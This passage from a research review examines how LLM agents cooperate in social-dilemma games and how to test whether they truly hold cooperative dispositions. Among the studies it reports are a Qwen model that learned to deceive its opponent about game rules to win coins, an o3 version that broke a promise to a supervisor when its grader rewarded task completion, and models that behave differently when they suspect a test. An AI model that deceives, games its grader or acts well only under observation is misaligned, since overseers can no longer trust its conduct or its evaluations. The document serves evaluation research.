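Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained each model on its own reward in three two-player games. The first was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the game's name left out and the moves labeled A and B so that models couldn't rely on having read about it. In the second, players bid for hats, books and balls. In the third, Trust-and-Split, players could also talk to each other.

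In each round of Trust-and-Split, the players receive private rock-paper-scissors hands. Coins are worth 10 points each to the player with the winning hand and 1 point each to the other. The players exchange messages, then each states how many of the 10 coins it wants. If the requests add up to more than 10, both shrink in proportion. When both players ask for everything, each gets five coins, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. When the player with the losing hand asks for nothing, the other gets all 10 coins and the average is 50. The player with the losing hand gives up 5 points so that its partner can gain 50, and it benefits later if its partner does the same when the hands are reversed.

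Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all ended up playing greedily in all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every model at first earned more than greedy players do, then gradually fell to their level. This is the clearest evidence that training on reward can erode a cooperative habit from a model's earlier training. The two harder games are weaker evidence of this because Llama and Gemma played badly from the start and moved directly to greedy play.

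In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents still told each other the truth about their hands and then asked for every coin. But when a Qwen model trained against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, it sometimes falsely claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore deserved the coins. GPT-OSS, running with little reasoning, went along with this. Qwen's reward rose over training while GPT-OSS's fell.

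Rewarding both players with the sum of their points produced generous agents that earned 49.9 points each when they played each other. Against a greedy agent, they earned 17.5 points while their opponent earned 50.6. Shared-reward agents showed the same weakness when they played with unfamiliar agents in Melting Pot.

Piche and colleagues tried to avoid both outcomes with a method called Advantage Alignment. An advantage, A, measures how much better a choice turned out for a player than the average of comparable games. Ordinary training strengthens agent 1's choice at time t in proportion to its own advantage. The new method uses

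$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma\, A^2_t \sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k$$

where A² is the partner's advantage and β sets the strength of the added term. The sum records how well agent 1 has been doing lately. Suppose a generous choice loses agent 1 a point and gains its partner 3, and βγ is 0.5. If the sum is 2, the total is −1 + 0.5 × 3 × 2 = 2, and the agent becomes more generous in such situations. If the sum is −2, the total is −4, and it becomes less so.

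The resulting agents earned 41.6 each when they played Trust-and-Split with one another. They lost only narrowly to greedy agents, 26.2 to 30.0. They also took some advantage of unconditional cooperators, earning 44.9 to their partners' 37.1, so "reciprocal" describes them better than "kind". Two of the eight training runs still produced greedy agents, and when the researchers tried the same settings on the model Olmo 3, its output broke down in all three runs.

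The designers built this reciprocity into the learning rule, and without the added term the agents became greedy in every run. But a new model that didn't use the rule, trained only on its own reward against a fixed Advantage Alignment partner, still learned to cooperate because exploiting that partner didn't increase its reward. Its cooperation is emergent in the same sense as the restraint of the harvesters who lived with one envious neighbor, and just as self-interested. It might not last with a partner that never retaliates.

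### Moral rewards and what they teach

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) trained a small language model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, with moral rewards like those they had designed for agents trained from scratch. The model played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and received either the utilitarian reward, which is the sum of both players' payoffs, or the deontological penalty for betraying a partner that has just cooperated. For comparison, they also trained models on the game's own payoffs. When a model trained on those payoffs was switched to a moral reward, it unlearned its selfish strategy. Some of the moral strategies also carried over to four other games in which two players each choose between two actions.

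This carry-over is hard to interpret because, in a further test, the models' apparent morality reversed when the researchers swapped the labels of the two actions. A model that has learned to consider its partner's payoff should follow the meaning of the labels, but these models had apparently learned, at least in part, to prefer one label. That preference would look like moral conduct in any new game that used the labels in the same way. Reshuffling the labels during training, as Mao and Perrault did with their menu, removes this shortcut.

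*MoralReason* (2025) separately objects that the four test games are too similar to the training game to prove much. It instead rewards a model for reasoning according to a given moral framework in written dilemmas, then tests the model on dilemmas outside the training set. After 150 training steps, models had shifted clearly toward utilitarian or deontological reasoning. Training for virtue ethics added little, apparently because the untrained model already leaned that way. Without a measurement of the untrained model, that lean could have been mistaken for an effect of training. Written dilemmas are an easier test than games in one respect, because a model loses nothing by recommending a sacrifice.

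Language models can also acquire such preferences without reinforcement learning. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) calculates what a purely selfish player and a morally motivated one would do in a Prisoner's Dilemma where one player moves first, then trains GPT-4o to imitate those choices. The model doesn't have to learn which choices earn rewards, so this method provides less evidence about how reward pressure shapes its behavior.

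### From games to ordinary tasks

The best evidence that training carries over more widely comes from *Pedagogical Games*, a 2026 conference paper. Its training games contain only numbers, with no moral language, but their rewards encode explicit moral aims. Training on them reduced harmful actions by up to 35% in interactive environments with unrelated content, which a preference for one label would not easily explain. The effect appeared only when the difficulty of the games suited the model's ability.

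It also appeared only after training on repeated public goods games, not after two-player reciprocity games. One possible reason is that an agent can do well in a two-player game by copying its partner's last move, whereas in a group it has to relate its own contribution to everyone's result. Researchers could test this guess with two-player public goods games. If it is right, the Prisoner's Dilemma, the most popular training game, may be among the least useful for teaching anything general.

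OpenAI researchers used realistic conversations instead of games. They trained a model on exchanges in fields such as health, law and education that put honesty, fairness or openness to correction under pressure, and they report evidence that the benefits extend beyond the training examples. These conversations are closer to ordinary requests than a game about numbers is, so what the model learns does not have to generalize as far.

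Ordinary training can also affect how models play games. *CoopEval* (2026) cites two 2025 studies in which models trained to reason at length cooperated less and free-rode more. If reasoning training is the cause, a model can be less cooperative from the start of Cleanup, even without any training on social dilemmas.

### When a model learns to please its grader

A model that cooperates after training may care about the group's result, or it may have learned to do whatever it thinks will score well. These two kinds of model behave identically as long as cooperation scores well. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior is guided by its beliefs about what is rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores its output.

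One way to measure reward-seeking is to take two copies of a model and train each further on a different set of invented documents. One set describes a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, and the other set reverses these preferences. Both copies then face the same task. The more their behavior differs in the direction their graders prefer, the more reward-seeking the model is. Stating the grader's preference in a prompt would work less well, because a capable model might recognize the test.

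The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of a training run that included no safety training. In one coding task, the model can finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
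| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version was more honest than the earlier one when it believed honesty would earn a higher score. Across 14 coding evaluations, the later versions also tended to side more with the grader on style, such as which quotation marks to use. The model's behavior changed little in conflicts between two parties other than the grader, so it had not just become more responsive to documents of any kind.

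The trend comes from one training run and varied between tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, by the pseudonymous researcher vigji (2026), tried the method on Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This kind of training therefore does not always produce reward-seeking.

A trait can spread because it tends to accompany whatever the grader rewards. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) models this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track traits under selection. If half of a model's answers are polite, and the polite ones happen to be more careful, training with a grader that scores only carefulness will still make the model more polite. In the paper's toy simulation, a trait with no effect on reward became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less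 common when the correlation was negative. A trait that never appeared could not spread, just as the model in Cleanup could not learn to turn.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce a framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more or less common. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of training, more varied tasks will favor strategies that work in all of them, including reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis from a toy mathematical model.

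If, hypothetically, 1,000 rewarded episodes are spread evenly across 10 worlds, a habit that helps in only one world can be reinforced about 100 times. With 100 worlds, that falls to about 10. The general strategy of working out what scores and doing it can be reinforced up to 1,000 times in either case. More varied training should therefore favor the general strategy, though this remains a prediction. The o3 results are compatible with it, but they compare earlier and later points in one run rather than runs with more and less varied training.

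If the prediction is right, it creates a problem for training cooperative models on games. Training on many different dilemmas is the natural way to correct a model that has merely learned to prefer one label, but it may also most favor a model that cooperates because cooperation earns reward.

### Controls for a training study

Researchers should first compare the trained model with the untrained one, using the same menu, prompt and memory. In Harvest, most of the apparent gain disappeared in that comparison. They should also run the training twice, once with each agent's own reward and once with the team reward. Cooperation under both would be much better evidence that the agents are willing to make sacrifices than cooperation under the team reward alone.

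One test keeps the payoffs but changes everything else about the rules, including the story, the labels and the order of the choices. A second test keeps the wording but reverses the payoffs, so the action that used to help the partner now hurts it. A model trained to maximize both players' points should switch actions in the second test but not in the first. In Harvest, the equivalent of the second test is an orchard where apples regrow no matter how many the agents take. If trained agents still stand and wait there, they have learned waiting as a habit rather than as a way to conserve apples.

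Held-out games need to differ from the training game in structure as well as in their numbers. Researchers could test a model trained in a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma in a five-player common-pool resource game, or in a case like the two sellers' price agreement, where cooperating harms people outside the game. Even a varied set of games can't expose a reward-seeker if cooperation earns reward in all of them. To detect one, researchers could adapt the method of Højmark and colleagues by teaching one copy of the model that its grader rewards the group's harvest and another copy that the grader rewards only the agent's own harvest, then placing both in the same orchard.

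## What the results tell us about the dispositions of pretrained agents

When five copies of a language model strip an orchard, researchers learn what those copies did on that map, with that prompt and those neighbors. Most readers want to know whether the model has a disposition to behave this way, meaning a stable tendency across situations. Knowing that would help them predict what the model will do with a shared budget or server.

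Repeating the same experiment doesn't show how a model behaves in other situations. Suppose a model free-rides 90% of the time in half of all situations and 10% of the time in the other half. A researcher who runs one situation 1,000 times will measure a rate near 90% or 10%, accurate to about two percentage points, although the average over all situations is 50%. To estimate the model's disposition to free-ride, the researcher has to vary the games, partners and wording as well as the random seed.

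### The case for generalizing

The best argument for the inference depends more on the situation than on the agent. In a social dilemma with greed, any agent gets more reward from free-riding on cooperators than from cooperating with them. An agent that learns from reward will therefore drift toward free-riding, whether it learns by changing network weights or written notes. Scarcity adds to the pressure, and an agent that sees its neighbors strip a patch has reason to eat fast too. The OpenSocialJax agents fit this account, since Guo and colleagues found notes in which agents gave up cleaning or restraint after watching the others.

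The same pressure can act on the people who choose the agents. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users whose AI assistants play social dilemmas. Each assistant uses one of three models and is instructed to be either collective or selfish. Users tend to copy others whose assistants earn more. When the assistants played in groups of 64, between 81% and 91% of users ended up with selfish ones, depending on the game, though no model's disposition had to change. The groups' total earnings were at most 23% of the way from the worst possible result to the best.

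But selection doesn't always favor selfishness. *CoopEval*, a 2026 comparison of ways to sustain cooperation, simulated higher-earning models replacing lower-earning ones. When players met repeatedly or could sign binding contracts, cooperation rose to between 90% and 100%. Selection favored whatever the rules made profitable. The argument from incentives is therefore strongest for populations that adapt under known rules, and weaker for a single model facing a dilemma for the first time.

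### The case against

An agent trained from scratch behaves as it does because of its world, its reward and its learning procedure, so a similar combination elsewhere should produce similar behavior. A pretrained agent's behavior can also come from its training text, its prompt or the character its developers trained into it.

These influences would generalize differently. A model that imitates how people in its training text treat a commons should behave similarly only in situations that resemble that text. A model that obeys the sentence "only your own score counts" should change its behavior when the user deletes that sentence. A trained character might persist both in new situations and without the sentence, but further training can alter it, so any finding applies only to the version of the model tested.

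Agents with any of several dispositions could therefore use up the orchard, and some of those dispositions would cause no trouble in an office. The two arguments lead to different predictions about what happens when a researcher changes only the payoffs.

### Does conduct respond to incentives?

The most direct test is *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (October 2026), which covers 3,950 games with five models. In its disaster game, described earlier, each player starts with 40 units, and the group averts the disaster if everyone pays an equal share of 20. If nobody pays, each player keeps all 40 unless the disaster strikes, which leaves an average of 36 when the risk is 10% and 4 when it is 90%. A group that wants the highest average should therefore pay nothing when the risk is below 50% and the equal share when it is above.

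Four of the five models paid roughly the equal share at every risk level above zero. Their average payments below and above 50% risk differed by at most 0.2 units. People respond much more to risk. In the original human experiment, half the groups reached the target at 90% risk and none did at 10%.

Dislike of risk can't explain the payments at zero risk, which protected nobody, though a strong dislike might lead a player to pay the equal share even at 10%. The researchers also tried a neutral prompt, without words such as "climate account" and "must", and then also told the player that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff". The table gives the average total each player paid out of 40.

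| Model | No risk, original prompt | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

At zero risk, neutral wording alone changed little, but stating the player's goal nearly eliminated Claude's and Gemini's payments. Their earlier generosity was therefore probably a default when they weren't told what the player wanted. Even with the goal stated, only GPT-5.6 Luna went from paying little at low risk to paying the full share at high risk.

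The models responded more to their partners than to the risk. In games with scripted partners who always paid the same amount, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in what four of the models paid. Risk explained at most 5%, though it would have explained half if the models had always chosen the best reply. Of 1,000 games with scripted partners, the models played only 186 exactly right, and in all of those the right answer was the equal share.

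When playing with five partners who always paid the maximum, Grok 4.20 paid another 16 units on average after the group had already reached its target, which could serve no purpose. The prompt didn't show a running total, so poor arithmetic may account for part of this.

These results partly undercut the argument from incentives, since an agent that ignores a temptation can't be corrupted by it. They also undercut any flattering interpretation of the cooperation. The results cover only five models, ten games per condition and one phrasing of the goal, so they don't establish that language models in general ignore incentives. In OpenSocialJax, where the prompt stated a selfish goal and agents could learn over five trials, four of the eight models shifted toward free-riding. My best guess is that the results differ because a stated goal and repeated feedback both matter, but no experiment has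 varied the two together.

### Does it hold across games and wordings?

CoopEval tested six models on four dilemmas, including a Prisoner's Dilemma and a three-player public goods game, and told them to maximize their own points. When they played a single round with no further arrangements, all the recent models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned at length first. On a scale where 0 is what players earn if all defect and 1 is what they earn if all cooperate, the models' average rose from 0.07 to 0.59 when they played the same partner repeatedly. It reached 0.70 when they could hand their decision to a mediator whose plan was public, and 0.80 with contracts. Whether these models appear to be defectors or cooperators therefore depends on the rules they are tested under.

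Reputation helped much less. When players changed partners every round and could see a new partner's record, the average was 0.32, and it fell to 0.23 when they could also see the records of that partner's past partners. In theory the fuller history should be enough to sustain cooperation, so the score partly reflects the models' difficulty in using it.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found larger differences between models. Seven copies of a model, given no goal in the prompt, played a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a pool, which grew by a factor of 1.6 before its members shared it equally. With all seven in one pool, each token returned only 0.23 tokens to the agent that gave it. Agents could also join a group whose members could reward and punish one another.

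| Model | Average contribution out of 20 | Share giving 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The researchers conclude that models trained to reason cooperate less. The gap between Llama and o1-mini persisted when they changed the payoffs and reworded the prompt, so it looks stable within this game. It is less clear that reasoning explains the gap. On average, o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned more, although the high reasoning setting had only one run, and CoopEval's newer models defected with or without reasoning. The experiments date from early 2025, so the ranking of models is now mostly of historical interest.

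GPT-4o appears in both studies. In the 15-round game it never gave 5 tokens or fewer, but in CoopEval's one-round public goods game it free-rode about 80% of the time. CoopEval's prompt told it to maximize its own points, and the game had no future rounds or sanctions. Either result alone could be mistaken for a general disposition of GPT-4o.

Wording can matter even when the game stays the same. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They then simulated populations of 12 players in which high-scoring players replaced others until only one attitude remained. Eight of the 12 started out aggressive, so aggression would win 67% of the time by chance.

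With ChatGPT-4o's strategies, aggression won 66% of the time under the standard prompt, 49% when the model first criticized and revised its strategy, and only 35% when the prompt presented the game as a story, such as a trade negotiation. But when each move had a 10% chance of flipping by accident, the effect of wording nearly disappeared, and the figures were 59%, 63% and 60%. Whether a model appears sensitive to wording may therefore depend on the rules of the game.

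Rankings of models are no more reliable, because they change from game to game. In the 2026 study, Willis and colleagues measured how well groups did as the share of selfish instructions rose. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite held up best in the public goods game, and Claude Haiku 4.5 held up best in a game where half the group has to contribute to avert a disaster. Group size also mattered. In a shared-resource game, Gemini did well in groups of four, but in groups of 64 it achieved only half of the possible gain even when every copy had a collective instruction.

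Models seem to differ in how they cooperate, as *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports. The study includes matches against fixed programs, so every model faces the same opponents. This is better for comparing models than self-play, where a generous model also has generous partners. The evidence doesn't support a single cooperativeness ranking that holds in every game.

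### Does it predict real work?

A disposition should predict behavior outside the game that revealed it. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) ran the largest test of this kind in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*. They had 41 open-weight models play six economic games. They then ran 17,388 simulations in which copies of a model formed four teams to analyze a dataset and write a scientific report. The teams had different jobs and shared one budget. Another language model scored each report from 0 to 1 for accuracy, quality and completeness.

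The table shows how each score changes when a model's behavior in a game rises by one standard deviation, controlling for the model's size and its results on three ability tests.

| Behavior in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More effort when the weakest member sets the result | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| More paid in to avert a disaster | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
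| More given to one's own group in a public goods game | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |
| More taken from a shared pool | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 (could be zero) |
| More taken when members can punish one another | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| More taken to build quality in a team production game | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |

If cooperativeness were a single trait that helped teams, the first three rows would be positive and the last three negative. Only the team production game has the expected sign throughout. Models that gave more to their group in the public goods game later wrote less accurate and less complete reports.

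Even the consistent row is hard to interpret. In that game, ten players draw on a common pool to raise the quality of their own work, and one poor contribution drags down a whole group. Under the published formula, if all ten take the same whole number of units, that number must be at least 6 for both groups to succeed. A model that takes 4 leaves more in the pool than one that takes 6, but it guarantees failure, so taking less stops being cooperative below some level.

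The two largest effects on quality, +0.651 and −0.520, come from nearly identical games and have opposite signs. This often happens when two predictors overlap so much that a regression can't separate their effects. The printed regression also has no term for other differences between models. It treats thousands of results as separate evidence, although the game scores vary across only 41 models, so the reported intervals are probably too narrow.

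Kumar and colleagues rightly describe their result as a predictive association, not a causal one, but their experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that cooperative disposition is a distinct property of models. All the teams in a simulation share the goal of producing the same report, and no agent earns anything by shirking, so the task measures teamwork only where agents have no private incentive to shirk. A prompt that asked models to think about what others were thinking made their play more cooperative but had no clear effect on accuracy or quality. If cooperative play caused better reports, that prompt should have helped more.

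The games may still be useful for screening, since a sweep of all six takes a median of 1.5 minutes and one science simulation takes 10.4 minutes. To show that the games reveal a disposition, researchers would need to use them to predict how models left out of the analysis behave in work where an agent can gain by letting its colleagues down.

### Recognizing a famous game

The Prisoner's Dilemma appears often in the text that language models train on, so a model may recall how people say one should play it without reasoning from the payoffs.

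*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) tests this by changing how the game is presented. Whenever the two moves were named Cooperate and Defect, the larger of its four models cooperated at or near 100%, even with different payoffs or a neutral framing. When the moves were renamed Circle and Square, all four models played an unsteady mixture of both. One model cooperated 2% of the time when the game was named and 100% of the time when the same payoffs appeared as a neutral task. Apparently the move names led most of the models to cooperate, while the name of the game led this one to defect. Each condition had only a handful of runs, but the changes are too large to dismiss.

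*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues the opposite, that models reason in Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments. It says that models can't have memorized matches against unfamiliar and partly random opponents, that each model has its own style, and that their written explanations sometimes track an opponent's pattern. The first argument is good evidence that models don't replay whole matches from memory, but they could still recall a general rule, such as copying the opponent's last move, and apply it to a new opponent. The different styles could likewise come from different rules.

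A model may recognize a game even when the prompt disguises it as a story. In their 2025 study, Willis and colleagues observed that models turned to game theory in response to such prompts. However, their procedure made this easier, because they gave the model a description of the actual game before it wrote the final strategy.

A better control is to change the payoffs. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) includes one version of each game that keeps the payoffs but replaces the story and labels, and another that changes the payoffs so that the well-known answer is wrong. In the altered repeated dilemma, for example, cooperating always earns more. Only a model that follows the payoffs should change its answer. Cleanup and Harvest need this control too, because papers and code describing them have been public for years.

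### Suspecting a test

A model may also behave differently because it thinks it is being evaluated. Anthropic has encountered this problem in evaluations of its Claude models, which have sometimes said they suspected they were being tested. If a model recognizes a test, its good conduct there is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

If a model free-rides less when it suspects a test, its overall rate could understate how often it free-rides in ordinary use. Suppose a model suspects a test in 900 of 1,000 episodes. It free-rides in 2% of those (18 episodes) and in 30% of the other 100 (30 episodes), for an overall rate of 4.8%. If it never suspected a test in ordinary use, the relevant rate would be 30%.

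In a sandbox world, the bias could go either way. A model may clean the river to make a good impression if it suspects that its morals are being tested. It may also strip the orchard if it thinks it is playing a video game where nobody gets hurt, just as a decent person may bluff at poker. Comparing episodes where the model mentions a test with episodes where it doesn't would help somewhat, but a model can suspect a test without saying so.

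A more convincing test would hide the dilemma in ordinary work. Willis, Zhao and colleagues give the example of many assistants sharing an online service that has a usage limit. Each can send requests as fast as it likes for its own user, or hold back so the service stays quick for everyone. An experimenter could give that situation the same payoffs as Harvest and see whether the model behaves the same way. If it did, both results would be more believable.

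### Playing a role

The prompt can also suggest a role to the model. Willis and colleagues (2026) had the same models write strategies under both collective and selfish instructions. The table shows how often these strategies cooperated in the public goods game, averaged over every possible history of the other players' moves.

| Model | Collective instruction | Selfish instruction |
|---|---|---|
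| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39% | 14% |

Changing the instruction moved Claude's rate by 60 points, while changing the model under the selfish instruction moved the rate by at most 6. Selfish behavior under a selfish instruction therefore mostly reflects the instruction rather than the model's own disposition.

Subtler cues can also change a model's choices. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment in which GPT-3.5's choices depended heavily on whether the prompt described a diplomatic relation or a casual friend. A model given no role falls back on a default, so leaving the role out doesn't remove the problem. In the 2025 study, ChatGPT-4o's "neutral" strategies cooperated with one another 99% of the time, almost the same rate as its "cooperative" ones. The researchers suspect that training to match human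 values produced this tendency.

Following a suggested role is a disposition, and it may be the most important one for a company that deploys agents, because the people who use an assistant write its instructions. A model that free-rides only on request is safer than one that free-rides by default, but only if its users instruct it carefully.

### Judging well and acting well

Asking the model what it thinks is right would not avoid these problems. Snoswell and colleagues distinguish understanding moral reasons from acting in accordance with them, and point out that the first does not predict the second in language models. All but one of the 69 evaluations they surveyed scored the model's verdicts on cases. The disaster game showed a similar gap for self-interest, since several models could say which choice earned more but didn't act on it.

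Sandbox worlds do better here because they record what agents do, but they share another weakness with the surveyed papers. By the survey's count, only one of the 69 papers made the model find the morally relevant facts in a raw stream of information. The rest supplied cases with those facts already picked out. A harness does the same when it tells agents that a bare patch never regrows. An agent that spares the patch has shown it can act on a warning, but it may still fail to notice a shared stock running low in a long log of routine messages. Researchers could put the regrowth rule in such a log and count how often agents look for it.

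### One claim worked through: "model M is a free-rider"

Suppose a model, M, plays Cleanup with four other models. The prompt tells each that only its own score counts. M clears 3% of the waste and collects 30% of the apples. That is free-riding in this episode. Whether M is a free-rider depends on further runs, each with several maps and seeds:

| Run | Result that supports the claim | Result that sinks or narrows it |
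|---|---|---|
| M alone in the world | M cleans, so it knows how | M never cleans, so it may not have worked out how |
| Scripted partners who clean too little, so that one more cleaner would raise the group's total | M keeps eating | M starts to clean, so it may have been dividing the work sensibly |
| The same world with no stated goal | M still free-rides | M cleans, so the instruction explains the first result |
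| Cleaning now earns M more than eating does | M cleans, so it follows the payoffs | M still eats, so habit is a better explanation |
| The same payoffs, presented as a shared computing quota | M lets others do the upkeep | M does its part, so the first result depended on the game's setting |
| Other models in M's place in every run above | M free-rides more than most | They all behave alike, so the situation explains the conduct |

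The last row is easy to forget. If M free-rides in 85% of episodes under the selfish instruction and the comparison models do so in 80%, M's high rate is mostly due to the instruction. But a 50-point difference when no goal is stated, with M free-riding in 60% of episodes and the others in 10%, would be attributable to M.

Scripted partners matter because copies of a model can end up in different roles, as the two GPT-6-Luna agents did when one cleaned and the other ate. M's conduct in Harvest would not settle the question, because holding back from harvesting and doing unrewarded work are different behaviors. If M also overharvests, the researcher can make a broader claim, but if it doesn't, "free-rider" may still be accurate for public goods.

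If every result falls in the middle column, a researcher could conclude that this version of M free-rides more than comparable models when others provide a public good and nobody has told it what to aim for. That conclusion goes beyond what a count of cleaned tiles can support, but it doesn't extend to M's motives or moral understanding, which would require the stronger evidence described earlier.

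### Which claims the evidence can carry

| Class | Claim | Reason, or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by worlds alone | "Five copies of this model emptied this orchard under this prompt." | It describes what happened |
| Supported by worlds alone | "This model is able to divide the cleaning with others." | One clear success, repeated with new seeds, is enough to show an ability |
| Supported by worlds alone | "Contracts raised these models' joint earnings in these games." | The researchers changed the rules and kept the models |
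| Supported only with further tests | "This model tends to free-ride." | New wordings, partners and public goods settings, with other models for comparison |
| Supported only with further tests | "This model cooperates because cooperation pays." | Runs with altered payoffs, including some where cooperating helps nobody |
| Supported only with further tests | "Model A is more cooperative than model B." | The same scripted partners for both, and a ranking that survives a change of game and group size |
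| Supported only with further tests | "Cooperative play predicts good conduct at work." | Predictions for unseen models, in work where shirking pays |
| Not supported | "Agents trained from scratch overharvest, so language models will do so for the same reason." | Instructions, remembered examples and trained character can produce the same result |
| Not supported | "Reasoning makes models selfish." | Recent models defected with and without it, and one model gave more with more of it |
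| Not supported | "A model that looks after the river is safe to deploy." | It may recognize the game, suspect a test or be playing the part in its prompt |
| Not supported | "This model is moral" or "this model is greedy." | The worlds record conduct in a few situations, and conduct alone leaves motives and understanding open |
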